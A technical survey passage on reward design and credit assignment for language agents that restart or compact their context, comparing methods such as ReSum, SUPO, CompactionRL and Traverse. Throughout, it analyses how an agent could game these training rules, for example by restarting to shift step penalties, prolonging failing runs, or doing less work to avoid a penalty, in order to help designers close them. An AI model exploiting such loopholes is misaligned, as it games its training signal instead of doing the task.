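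### When the agent decides to restart

In these experiments, the software started a new attempt after a verified failure. An agent that decides for itself when to restart usually has to do so without a verified result, and its submission is final. If abandoning an attempt counts as a separate episode with reward 0, submitting an attempt with a 5% chance of success has a higher expected reward than abandoning it, even if a fresh attempt would succeed 20% of the time.

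Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, give the restart a value. They cut sampled solutions at random points and let the model continue each one several times. A continuation earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model chooses to restart, it earns the estimated chance of solving the problem from scratch,

$$P(\text{correct})\,\frac{1-P(\text{restart})^R}{1-P(\text{restart})},$$

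where $R$ is the number of rounds allowed. The probabilities come from continuations of the other partial solutions to the same problem, so the current attempt can't directly inflate its own restart reward. If 40% of those are correct, 30% restart and $R$ is 2, a restart earns 0.52.

Restarts rose from 0.5% of responses to over 30%, and the models outperformed ones trained with DAPO on the same number of generated tokens. An earlier test by Wang and colleagues helps explain why restarting was useful. A model continuing from the first fifth of a wrong solution was often much less accurate than when it started from scratch.

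The restart reward doesn't penalize the extra tokens. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing correctly should restart under this formula, even if it has nearly finished. Suppose finishing takes 1,000 more tokens, restarting takes 10,000, and each thousand lowers the reward by 0.01. Then finishing is worth 0.49 and restarting 0.42. Wang and colleagues report a better trade-off between accuracy and computation at test time than majority voting, so the restarts were not simply wasteful. A designer who wants to limit token use should still include a penalty for it in the reward.

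The agent can also choose where to restart from. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have the model locate a faulty step in its own reasoning, return there and generate several continuations. This worked better than returning to random steps. When a trainer compares each continuation only with others from the same step, choosing an easy step raises their average reward but gives none of them an advantage over the rest. The model's choice still affects which parts of its reasoning get more training.

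### Reward per episode and reward per step

Restarts also raise the question of what a designer should maximize. A thorough strategy might earn 1.0 in an episode of 100 steps, while a quick one earns 0.5 in 20 steps. The thorough strategy earns more per episode. The renewal-reward formula gives the long-run reward per step:

$$\text{reward per step}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{reward per episode}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{steps per episode}]}.$$

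The thorough strategy earns an average reward of 0.01 per step, and the quick one earns 0.025. In 1,000 steps, the thorough strategy completes 10 episodes and earns a total reward of 10, while the quick one completes 50 and earns 25.

The quick strategy is better if there is always another task of equal value and steps are the scarce resource. If the agent has to solve one particular task, further successes on it are worth nothing, and reward per step is the wrong measure. The quick strategy also loses its advantage if each reset takes as long as 60 steps, because both strategies then earn 0.00625 reward per step.

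The formula divides the average reward per episode by the average number of steps per episode. Calculating each episode's reward per step and then averaging those rates repeats the mistake behind the 36%. For example, if every episode earns a reward of 1, and half take 10 steps while the other half take 190, the true rate is 0.01 per step, but the average of the episodes' rates is 0.053.

*Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) derives the formula by treating training as an endless loop in which each episode's end leads to the start of the next. It also shows that the policy gradient of reward per episode equals the average update per step multiplied by one less than the mean episode length. Code that averages over steps usually omits this factor as if it were constant, but the factor changes as the agent learns. In a test on the simulated robot Hopper, episodes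 became seven times longer, and after 100 updates the estimates without the factor deviated significantly from the true gradient.

With a single task, the missing factor changes only the size of the update, but in a batch that mixes tasks with different episode lengths, it can also change the direction. For example, if a trainer collects equal numbers of steps from a task with 20-step episodes and one with 100-step episodes, and averages over all steps, the longer task's gradient gets only about a fifth as much weight as the shorter task's.

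### How short episodes fill a batch

Averaging over episodes under a fixed step budget has the opposite effect. If the software collects 1,000 steps from each of those two tasks, the batch contains 50 short episodes and 10 long ones, so the short task gets 83% of the weight. If each restart begins a new episode, an agent can increase a task's share of the batch by restarting more often. Fixing the number of chains per task and giving each chain equal weight prevents this.

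Asynchronous collection favors short episodes even without a step budget. Suppose 100 workers start together, half on 20-step episodes and half on 100-step ones. If the trainer takes the first 50 episodes to finish, the batch contains only short ones. But if the workers keep drawing new tasks at random, both kinds eventually finish equally often.

Developers of large models have seen this imbalance at startup. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes limiting the number of simultaneous runs from each dataset and discarding short samples that return early. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that the imbalance can create a false association between length and reward. The software it describes generates several batches' worth of runs before the first update, then fills each batch with one run from every length range. If the ranges have fixed boundaries, this overrepresents rare lengths,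 and an agent could raise a run's chance of selection by giving it an unusual length.

Huang's analysis suggests waiting instead until the mix of data settles. In his tests on simulated robots, the distribution of states settled after about 2 average episode lengths for Hopper and 24 for Humanoid, but kept cycling for HalfCheetah. Adding a random wait at the start of each episode made the distribution settle after about 3 episode lengths for both Humanoid and HalfCheetah. For language agents, staggering the workers' start times might have a similar effect.

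### Agents that learn to reset their environment

A software sandbox may be easy to reset, but a robot may need a person to put everything back. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that ordinary episodic training hides this work, and that algorithms designed for effortless resets can perform poorly without them. Its benchmark includes a setting in which an agent trains without regular resets and is then tested in ordinary episodes.

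In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to do a task and another to return the robot to its starting position. Before the task policy takes each action, the software checks the value that the reset policy's critic assigns to that action. If that value is below a threshold, the software blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. The experimenter has to reset the environment only after several failed attempts to return.

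| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Grid with inescapable squares | Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%, with no increase in the steps needed to solve the task |
| Pushing a puck | Same final reward with half the manual resets, but somewhat slower learning |
| Running near a cliff | Far fewer manual resets (by a factor of about ten) and a higher final reward |

Eysenbach and colleagues also trained an agent without resets to catch a ball in a cup. Once it had caught the ball, the agent kept it in the cup because this earned the maximum reward. It therefore never practiced catching, and it failed when the ball started below the cup. Penalizing resets without requiring any could lead a language agent to behave similarly, for example by staying in a state where it already does well.

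The task policy and the reset policy have separate rewards, so returning to the start doesn't count as success on the task. Designers of language agents can do the same when an agent cleans up its sandbox before a retry. The cleanup should have its own score, and its steps should count toward the chain's total.

### State that survives a reset

The 20% pooled rate assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. This is unlikely if the agent remembers its failures or finds its old files. In *MAGE*, the agent writes a reflection after each episode, and each reflection stays in context for all later episodes.

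*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes a less deliberate case. Fully resetting a phone takes several minutes, so the software only returns to the home screen between episodes. Files and clipboard contents can remain, and social media posts can't be undone locally. The paper presents this carryover as useful preparation for real devices, but its initial experiments include periodic full resets because leftover changes could otherwise make the tasks trivial.

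Suppose the first attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and notes from it raise the success rate of every later attempt to 50%. The pooled success rate is then 38%, which describes neither the first attempt nor the later ones. The per-attempt rule can also discourage the exploration that produces good notes, because exploring can make the first attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose exploring lowers the first attempt's success rate to 10% but produces the notes that raise later attempts to 50%. The agent then solves 94% of tasks within five attempts, compared with 67% if it doesn't explore or use notes and every attempt succeeds 20% of the time.

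Feedback can raise success on later attempts without improving the model's reasoning. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random and never repeats an answer is right 25% of the time on the first attempt and 50% within two attempts. Dao and colleagues acknowledge this problem for multiple-choice tasks, and their derivation assumes that earlier answers affect later ones only through the fact that they failed.

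*R³L* (2026) gives an example in which carried-over text helped an agent search. In a simulated house, the agent used up 25 steps without checking the armchair that held a keychain. On the retry, with guidance from a reflection on the places it had missed, it succeeded in 8 steps. The trainer then removes the guidance from the retry's context. The model learns to search well without the guidance, but the update pairs its actions with a different context from the one in which it chose them.

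When files survive a restart, the reward can also omit the penalty for work done before it. Suppose an agent writes a correct patch in 90 steps, saves it, restarts, and applies it in 5 steps. Success earns 1, and each step subtracts 0.005.

| Rule | 95 steps without a restart | Restart after 90 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last attempt counts | 0.525 | 0.975 |
| Each attempt is an episode | 0.525 | −0.45, then 0.975 |
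| Whole chain with full cost | 0.525 | 0.525 minus the cost of the reset |

The restart is worthwhile only under the first rule. Under the per-attempt rule, the two returns add up to the same 0.525, but the attempt that did the work gets the penalty and the attempt that used that work gets the reward. The whole-chain rule avoids both problems. If an agent can restart on its own and anything survives the reset, a designer should treat the chain as one episode, reward success once, and penalize all steps and resets. Before treating the attempts as independent, the designer should wipe files, clipboard, notes and external accounts, and start each attempt with a fresh context.

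To measure how much the information that survives a restart helps, a developer can use the setup in *VRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-control agents. Each agent gets up to a fixed number of complete attempts and stops at its first success. Some agents carry text from their failures into the next attempt, and others don't. All conditions share the same recorded first attempt, so luck on that attempt can't explain differences in their results. The benchmark reports model calls, tokens and steps separately from the number of attempts.

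State can also pass between runs in the same GRPO group, for example through a shared account or a reused sandbox. One run's actions then affect the other runs' rewards, and the group average is no longer independent of those actions. Counting every attempt in a chain against its reward does not fix this, so each run in a group needs its own clean environment, even if the attempts within a run share one.

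## How to divide one reward among the segments of a compacted run

Unlike a restart, a compaction continues the same attempt in a new context window. The run still gets one score at the end, but the trainer now has several segments and must assign each one an advantage and a weight. In most current systems, the software starts compaction at a set context length, so the agent influences the segment boundaries only indirectly.

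### Why each segment gets the whole reward

Write $a_k$ for the $k$-th token the model generates and $c_k$ for the context it saw at that moment. The probability of a run is the product of all the $\pi_\theta(a_k\mid c_k)$ and the probabilities of the tool outputs, which don't depend on the weights. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so for a run with reward $R$ and $K$ segments the policy gradient is

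$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{s=1}^{K}\ \sum_{k\in s}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid c_k)\Big].$$

*Beyond the Context Window* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this result as the basis of SUPO, an algorithm for training agents with compaction. Compaction changes the model's input, $c_k$, but every token keeps the full reward $R$. Splitting the reward equally among run B's three segments would be a mistake, because B's tokens would get a third of the credit that A's tokens get for the same success.

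A summary belongs in the update if the policy wrote it. Its tokens are then among the $a_k$ in the formula and get the same reward as the rest. If another model wrote the summary, it is part of the environment, like a search result, and the loss mask should exclude it.

### Three systems that share the final reward

*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains web-search agents with a method called ReSum-GRPO. When the agent's 32,000-token window is full, a separate 30-billion-parameter model summarizes the history, and the agent continues from the question and the summary. The developers trained the summarizer beforehand on more than 9,000 examples, and reinforcement learning doesn't change it. The trainer compares the final rewards of eight runs, computes one advantage for each run and copies it to all of that run's segments.

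SUPO works similarly, except that the agent writes its own summaries and learns from them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does the same with its coding model Composer. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes the method. At a fixed token count, the software inserts a request to summarize and gives the model room to think first. Every token the model produced then gets the final reward.

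| | ReSum-GRPO | SUPO | Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction starts | At the token limit | At 95% of the window | At a fixed token count |
| Who writes the summary | A separate model | The agent | The agent |
| Summary tokens in the update | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the loss averages over | Segments | Tokens | No length normalization |
| Runs that exceed the overall limit | Count as failures | Masked | Not masked |

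All three papers report gains from training with compaction. Wu and colleagues tested three model sizes on three search benchmarks. Agents trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 25.4% when they used summaries at test time, and agents trained with ReSum-GRPO averaged 27.7%. The ReSum-GRPO agents could also make 60 tool calls per training run instead of 40, so compaction may not explain the whole difference.

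In an earlier version of the SUPO paper, *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (2025), an agent with a 4,000-token window and up to seven summaries solved 47.7% of a set of function-calling problems, compared with 44.5% for an agent trained with GRPO and a single 32,000-token window. The poster for *Beyond the Context Window* reports 55.0% for SUPO and 48.0% for GRPO on a software engineering benchmark, but there SUPO had ten windows, each the size of GRPO's single window.

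Composer's trained summaries average about 1,000 tokens, while a carefully written summarization prompt produced more than 5,000. Cassano and Rush report that the trained summaries also halved the error that compaction causes. That comparison shows the value of training the summary, but none of these results shows how best to weight the segments.

### How much of the update each run gets

The trainer still has to choose a divisor for the sum over tokens. Let $G$, $M$ and $N$ be the numbers of runs, segments and generated tokens in the group, $L_i$ the number of tokens in run $i$, and $n_s$ the number in segment $s$. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* gives divisors for turns that also work for segments. The table uses them for the four example runs, which have 1, 3, 1 and 4 segments and 20,000, 24,000, 20,000 and 26,000 tokens.

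| Rule | Weight of one token | A | B | C | D | Marker-moving test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over segments | $1/(M n_s)$ | 11% | 33% | 11% | 44% | Fails |
| Average over tokens | $1/N$ | 22% | 27% | 22% | 29% | Passes |
| Equal weight per run | $1/(G L_i)$ | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | Passes |
| Fixed constant $c$ | $1/c$ | 22% | 27% | 22% | 29% | Passes |

ReSum-GRPO averages over segments, which gives run D four times as much of the update as run C, although both runs failed after the same amount of work. The earlier marker-moving test covered the first three rules. A fixed constant also passes, as long as the baseline is the average over runs.

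In ReSum-GRPO, the summaries come from another model, so each run in the example would have exactly 20,000 trainable tokens. Averaging over tokens would then give every run 25% of the weight, the same as weighting runs equally. Averaging over segments would still give 11%, 33%, 11% and 44%.

Averaging over tokens and dividing by a constant produce the same shares, but with the token average, lengthening one run lowers the weight of every token in the group. If D grows by 20,000 tokens, the weight of each token in A falls from 1/90,000 to 1/110,000. With a constant divisor, that weight stays the same.

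The choice of divisor can also affect whether an agent learns to stop. Suppose run D has made an error it can't undo, and can either submit at 20,000 tokens or continue to 26,000. It fails either way, with an advantage of −1. The table shows, in millionths, how strongly the update pushes down each of D's tokens when the other three runs are unchanged and $c$ is 80,000.

| Rule | Submit at 20,000 tokens | Continue to 26,000 tokens |
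|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per run | 12.5 | 9.6 |
| Average over tokens | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| Fixed constant | 12.5 | 12.5 |

With equal weight per run, the update discourages continuing less than submitting, so the agent learns to prolong failing runs. In a run that is certain to succeed, the same weighting favors stopping early. Averaging over tokens produces a weaker version of this bias, which shrinks further if the average covers a large batch. Dividing by a constant avoids the bias because it only rescales the sum in the policy gradient.

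In its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor removes GRPO's length normalization because it introduces a length bias. Cursor also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four runs all succeed, but one loses 0.01 to a length penalty because its summaries used extra tokens. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the penalized run an advantage of −1.73, compared with −0.0075 without the division. A trainer that combines a length penalty with ordinary GRPO could therefore strongly discourage compaction on easy tasks, where all runs succeed.

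With a constant divisor, one very long run can dominate an update and make it noisy. This may partly explain why equal weight per run beat equal weight per token in the coding experiment by He and colleagues. The constant is still the better choice for a designer who mainly wants to keep the agent from gaining by moving boundaries or adding length.

### Counting segments in the baseline

Lu and colleagues also tested a version of SUPO whose baseline averages over segments instead of runs. Accuracy fell from 47.7% to 42.1% on the function-calling problems and from 53.0% to 49.0% on a search benchmark. These differences amount to about seven of the 128 function-calling test problems and four of the 100 search problems.

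They suspect that long successful runs add many copies of the reward 1 to the average, which lowers those runs' advantage. This explanation holds only if successful runs have more segments than failed ones. In the four-run example, the failed runs have five segments and the successful ones four, so the segment baseline raises a success's advantage from 1 to 1.12. If B had five segments and D only one, six of the eight segments would belong to successes, and a success's advantage would fall to 0.58. It is plausible that successful runs have more segments on hard tasks that need several windows.

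### Equal weight per segment within each run

Some designers try to correct for the number of segments in a run, n, by giving each segment a weight of 1/n. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026), which trains a model to write small programs for AI chips, averages first over the tokens in a segment, then over the segments in a run, and then over runs. Each run gets the same total weight no matter how often its context is compacted.

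Tokens within a run can still have very different weights. Suppose run B has segments of 11,000, 11,000 and 2,000 tokens. Each segment gets a third of B's weight, so a token in the short segment counts 5.5 times as much as one in a long segment. The table gives the weight per token in millionths, before and after a change that counts the last two segments as one.

| Rule | First segment | Second segment | Third segment |
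|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per segment within the run | 7.6 → 11.4 | 7.6 → 9.6 | 41.7 → 9.6 |
| Equal weight per run | 10.4 → 10.4 | 10.4 → 10.4 | 10.4 → 10.4 |

An agent that submits soon after a compaction produces a short last segment, and the agent's final steps then dominate the run's update. The trainer can prevent this by weighting each segment by its share of the run's tokens, $n_s/L_i$. Each token then gets a weight of $1/(GL_i)$ wherever the segment boundaries fall.

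The same system also adjusts each segment's reward by averaging the segment's progress with the final score. It measures progress by scoring the program at the start and end of the segment. If the score goes from 0 to 0.6, then down to 0.4 and up to 0.9, the three segments get 0.75, 0.35 and 0.70. Unlike a shared reward, this can separate a useful repair from a step that made the program worse. But the reward depends on where the segment boundaries fall. If the last two segments counted as one, all their tokens would get 0.60. A segment spent finding a problem without fixing it also gets no credit for progress.

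*Self-Credit* (2026) has the agent end each summary with a list of the few turns that mattered most, and uses these lists to assign credit. Since compaction starts only at certain thresholds, the turns in a short last segment might never appear in a list. The software therefore prompts the agent for one more summary after the final answer and uses it only to assign credit.

### How the agent changes boundaries it does not control

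Even when the software starts compaction, the agent can learn to change how often it happens. SUPO masks runs that exceed 100 steps or the maximum number of summaries. When Lu and colleagues removed this mask, more and more runs finished within a single window, and success among runs with a summary fell to zero during training. Runs that reach the limit usually have several compactions, so penalizing them also penalizes their summaries and long searches. The agent can avoid the penalty by doing less work.

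On the search benchmark, accuracy was 44.0% without the mask and 53.0% with it. Lu and colleagues ended the training without the mask after three epochs instead of five because performance had deteriorated, so the final figures come from unequal amounts of training. One disadvantage of the mask, described earlier, is that it removes the direct penalty for not finishing.

SUPO's published procedure could let the agent keep some actions out of the update. When a tool result pushes the context past the threshold, the software drops that tool call and its result before asking for the summary, so that a very long result can't overflow the window. But the stored segment then doesn't contain the call, so the call's tokens appear in no training sample, even though the call may have changed a file. A designer can avoid this by training on the call in its original context and dropping it only from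 the text that the agent summarizes.

### CompactionRL: a critic across several windows

CompactionRL, the method of Li and colleagues, uses PPO with a critic instead of a group average and collects one run per task.

The software starts compaction when the window is nearly full, at most three times per run, and the policy learns from the summaries it writes. In an experiment with a fixed coding agent, the success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% when only the model that wrote the summaries changed. The policy gets no separate reward for the quality of a summary, but a later section examines adding one.

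Li and colleagues treat each summary as a segment separate from the work before it. This makes averaging over segments even more uneven. The four example runs would have 1, 5, 1 and 7 segments, and the five summaries would get 36% of the update though they contain only 11% of the tokens. CompactionRL therefore averages over all generated tokens in the batch.

The second problem is computing advantages with GAE when the trainer processes each segment separately. A simple implementation places the final reward at the end of every segment. For a token in the first segment, the reward then appears several segments too early, so the token gets too much credit when $\lambda$ is below 1.

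Let $\hat A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$ be the advantage that this simple method gives to token $i$ of segment $s$, and $N_{>s}$ the number of trainable tokens in all later segments of the run. Cross-segment GAE, the correction Li and colleagues propose, is

$$\hat A_{s,i}=(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\,\hat A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}.$$

For token $i$ in a segment with $n_s$ tokens, the local calculation multiplies the reward by $(\gamma\lambda)^{n_s-i}$. The correction changes this factor to $(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}+n_s-i}$, whose exponent is the token's distance from the end of the whole run.

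### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues trained two models, with 30 and 106 billion parameters. They tested both on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix real software issues, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of command-line tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, with compaction allowed during the test in every row.

| Training | SWE-bench, 30B | Terminal-Bench, 30B | SWE-bench, 106B | Terminal-Bench, 106B |
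|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| PPO without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| CompactionRL, summary tokens masked | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |
| CompactionRL without token-level loss | | | 60.0 | 21.3 |
| CompactionRL without cross-segment GAE | | | 63.0 | 22.5 |
| SUPO, in Li and colleagues' implementation | | | 61.8 | 21.3 |

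On SWE-bench Verified, the models achieved most of the improvement even with the summary tokens masked from the update, but on Terminal-Bench they improved little or not at all unless those tokens were included. The 106-billion-parameter model's summaries became longer during training when their tokens counted and shorter when they were masked.

Removing the token-level loss eliminated almost the entire gain, which fits the calculation above. If every segment has equal weight, a token in a 2,000-token summary counts ten times as much as a token in run A's single segment of 20,000. The experiment is evidence against averaging over segments, but it doesn't show which alternative is best because it doesn't compare the token average with equal weight per run or a constant divisor.

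The comparison with SUPO changes several things at once, including the critic, the group size and the advantage calculation. SUPO scored lower even though its rule passes the marker-moving test, so boundary-invariance alone doesn't make a method effective.

Li and colleagues also trained the larger model without compaction in a 160,000-token window. Tested in that window, it scored 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 22.1% on Terminal-Bench, below CompactionRL on both. But CompactionRL could use up to four 80,000-token windows, twice as many tokens in total. With a single 160,000-token window and no compaction, the CompactionRL model scored 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified, so part of what it learned depends on having compaction available.

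Each result is the average of three evaluation runs of one trained model, with standard deviations of up to 2.8 points, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. An example is the 1.5-point difference that training on summaries made for the 30-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified. Li and colleagues report that two further training runs of CompactionRL with different random seeds performed similarly.

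### Does cross-segment GAE remove the effect of boundaries?

Li and colleagues state that their correction only approximates GAE over the full run. The analysis below, which is not from the paper, uses the published formula to derive the difference between the correction and full-run GAE.

If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the local advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before the token, $R-V(x_{s,i})$, and the correction factor is 1. Neither depends on where the segment ends, so the advantages pass the marker-moving test.

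If $\lambda$ is below 1, the factor gives the reward the right discount but also shrinks everything else in the local advantage. Suppose the critic's prediction rises three tokens after a given token, within the same segment. Full GAE multiplies that rise by $(\gamma\lambda)^3$, but the corrected version multiplies it by $(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}+3}$, as if it had happened several windows later. The corrected version also ignores changes in the prediction after the segment ends.

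The three-token episode used earlier shows the difference. The critic predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Calculation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GAE, no boundary | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Boundary after token 2, no correction | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Boundary after token 2, corrected | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Boundary after token 1, corrected | 0.125 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

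The first two tokens get too much credit without the correction and too little with it. Moving the boundary from after token 2 to after token 1 changes both amounts, so the rule fails the test.

CompactionRL uses a $\lambda$ much closer to 1, but its runs are also much longer. In its formula, $\lambda=1-1/(1.5\,l)$, the response length $l$ could mean the length of the whole run or of one segment, which would give different values of $\lambda$. Suppose run D has four segments of 6,500 tokens each, counting each summary with the work before it.

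| Meaning of $l$ | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, 26,000 tokens | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1 |
| One segment, 6,500 tokens | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1 |

These factors multiply the entire advantage, so they give late segments more weight. Suppose that at the end of D's first segment the agent finds the cause of a bug, the critic's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and stays there, and the run succeeds. With $l$ equal to the whole run, the decisive token's advantage is 0.42 under full GAE and 0.30 under the corrected version. With $l$ equal to one segment, the advantages are 0.33 and 0.07 respectively, and moving a marker would also change $\lambda$.

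The factor also depends on how much the agent writes later. Suppose $\lambda=1-1/39{,}000$ and the first segment of a failed run ends with a critic prediction of 0.5. If the agent gives up after another 5,000 tokens, the last token of that segment gets −0.44. If it continues for 20,000 tokens before failing, the same token gets −0.30. Early decisions thus receive a smaller penalty when they lead to longer failures. Under full GAE, the penalty depends on when the critic's prediction falls, regardless of how much text follows.

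We can't tell from the ablation how much of the gain came from correcting the reward's timing, because the factor also reduces the weight of early segments. A developer could separate the two effects by comparing the correction with full GAE.

Li and colleagues chose the approximation because full GAE passes information from later segments to earlier ones, which they say prevents parallel processing within a batch. The expensive part, however, is running the critic on the text, and the trainer can still do that for all segments in parallel. It can then collect the predictions for each run and compute the advantages in one pass from the last token to the first:

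$$\hat A_k=r_k+\gamma V(c_{k+1})-V(c_k)+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{k+1}.$$

Here $c_{k+1}$ is the context of the next generated token, even if that token is in a new window. The reward appears only once, at the end of the run, and the value after the last token is zero. The formula doesn't use segment markers. The trainer has to keep a run's predictions together, but the calculation takes only a few arithmetic operations per token. If keeping them together is impractical, setting $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 for the policy's advantages also makes them independent of segment boundaries, but the estimates are noisier.

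How a trainer fills its batches can bring the dependence back. Li and colleagues give the batch size as 128 segments in their comparison of training resources. If a batch is full at 128 segments, it can hold 128 runs like A but only 18 like D, which has seven segments when each summary is its own segment. The first batch has 2.56 million tokens and the second 468,000, so under a token average each token in the second batch counts about 5.5 times as much. SUPO instead collects a fixed number of tasks and runs per task, accepts however many segments result, and pads the last part of the batch with empty segments whose loss mask is zero. *Traverse* trains only on the last segment of each run, which avoids the problem of several segments per run but lets an agent that can start compaction itself decide which of its actions are trained on.

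## What changes when the agent chooses when to compact

An agent that can start compaction through a tool can move a boundary with a single call after almost any turn. How the trainer treats that call therefore matters much more than under a fixed threshold.

### An agent that closes its own segments

*Traverse* trains a 35-billion-parameter model to answer hard web-search questions. The model has a context window of 256,000 tokens and can take at most 512 turns. To compact its context, the agent calls a tool named Seal Memory and fills in a form with verified facts, dead ends, unexplored leads and its next step. The software then clears the context, and the agent continues from the question and the completed form.

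After every tool call, the software shows the agent how many tokens and turns it has left. Compaction refreshes the token budget but not the turn budget. If the agent fills its window without compacting or answering, the run ends and counts as a failure.

The developers first fine-tuned the model on runs by a stronger model, masking turns in which the stronger model compacted too early or after it had already found the answer. They then used reinforcement learning, giving each run a single advantage based on whether its final answer was correct.

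### Two collapses from training on every segment

*Traverse* compares three rules for using that advantage. The table gives accuracy, averaged over three attempts, on 185 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. In WideSearch, the agent has to compile whole tables of information, and the two scores measure correct rows and correct individual entries. The WideSearch scores before reinforcement learning are calculated from the reported gains.

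| Training | BrowseComp | WideSearch, rows | WideSearch, entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.4 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| All segments, equal weight per segment | 51.7 | 46.3 | 66.2 |
| All segments, each weighted by one over the run's segment count | 57.8 | 40.1 | 59.5 |
| Last segment only | 65.2 | 49.7 | 71.1 |

Training only on the last segment did best on both benchmarks. Giving every run equal weight helped on BrowseComp but hurt on WideSearch, so uneven weights can't be the whole problem. The 4.8-point gain on BrowseComp is about nine questions, and the comparison reports no spread over repeated training runs. The 13.5-point gap between the best and worst rules is harder to attribute to chance.

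The two rules that used every segment failed in opposite ways. With equal weight per segment, the agent improved at first, then compacted later and later until it almost stopped compacting, and more and more runs ended because the window was full. With the weights divided by the number of segments, accuracy began to fall around step 20. Between steps 25 and 30, the agent started compacting much earlier and more often, and it repeated searches in loops.

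*Traverse* attributes the failures to credit assignment, but the segment weights may help explain why they differed. In the four-run example, successful run B has two compaction calls and failed run D has three. If each segment has equal weight and similar length, the calls get a total push of 2 − 3 = −1, so the update directly discourages compaction. Dividing each run's push by its segment count changes the total to 2/3 − 3/4, or about −0.08. It also limits the correction for excessive compaction, since a failed run with nine compaction calls pushes them down by 9/10 in total, hardly more than the 3/4 for run D. This calculation covers only the direct effect on the calls and assumes that failed runs compact more often.

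### The argument for training only the last segment

*Traverse* argues that a final score is weak evidence of what happened several segments earlier. A run may have recovered only because its last compaction removed misleading evidence, or it may have found good evidence early and failed because of a mistake at the end. The last segment is closest to the score, so its update should be less noisy. Training on one segment per run also keeps the amount of training work constant, however often the agent compacts.

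According to the paper, the agent can learn to compact even though the earlier segments are missing from the update, because the trainer penalizes the alternatives. Every segment ends when the agent answers, compacts or overflows the window. An overflow makes the segment the last one, and the trainer penalizes it. An answer given too early is likely to be wrong, and the trainer penalizes that too. Because both penalties make those endings less likely, they make compaction more likely.

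This only works if overflows count as failures. Under overlong filtering, the trainer would mask those runs and remove much of the incentive to compact.

### What the agent's timing leaves out of the update

The following is an inference from the published rule. *Traverse* does not report that its agent exploited the rule, and the agent's use of compaction stayed stable during training.

A successful compaction call ends its segment, so it can never be in the last one. The update therefore contains no successful compaction call and no summary. It can include a compaction call only if the software rejected it. If the agent tries to compact when its own summary shows that it already has the answer, the software rejects the call, the agent has to continue in the same segment, and the trainer gives the call a negative advantage. Direct training on compaction calls can therefore only discourage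 them.

In the four example runs, B's segments are 8,000 tokens long and D's are 6,500. The rule keeps all 20,000 tokens of A and C for training, but only 8,000 of B's 24,000 and 6,500 of D's 26,000. It leaves out all five compaction calls and all 10,000 summary tokens.

Suppose D had compacted its context 500 tokens before submitting its wrong answer. The failure would still count, but the whole negative update would apply to those 500 tokens. If the agent had accepted a false claim in its first segment and copied it into every summary, the update would penalize correct reasoning from the summary in the last segment and would not directly correct the original mistake.

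The indirect signal can also point the wrong way. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of being right if it answers now and a 60% chance if it compacts and continues. It currently compacts 10% of the time. The table gives the average update to the model's raw score for compacting, omitting the division by the standard deviation and any differences in segment length.

| Average reward in the group | Training on the whole run | Training on the last segment |
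|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.027 | −0.009 |
| 0.33 | +0.027 | +0.003 |
| 0.50 | +0.027 | +0.018 |

Compaction doubles the chance of success, and whole-run training encourages it equally in every row. Last-segment training uses only the runs in which the agent answered, so it compares their 30% success rate with the group average. If 30% is above that average, the update encourages answering and discourages compaction. If compaction instead lowered the chance of success to 10%, whole-run training would give −0.018, but the right-hand column would stay the same for the same group averages.

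In the middle row, the group average equals the average reward from this point onward, so the update has the right sign. But it is only a tenth of the right size, because the agent compacts a tenth of the time. In the same way, masking truncated runs for the policy alone shrank the credit for finishing. An agent that hardly ever compacts would get almost no signal about whether it should, so the earlier fine-tuning is important.

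The argument in *Traverse* is stronger when the window is nearly full, because continuing without compaction then leads to an overflow and a reward of zero. That reward is never above the group average, so the update can't reinforce the choice to continue. The indirect signal is least reliable earlier in the window, where an agent-triggered tool is supposed to be most useful.

Two things limit the damage. The same weights produce every segment, so better searching in the last segment should carry over to earlier ones. The agent also can't be sure which segment will be last. But it sees how many turns remain after every call, and a segment that begins with few turns left is probably the last. Training could therefore improve its behavior mainly when few turns remain.

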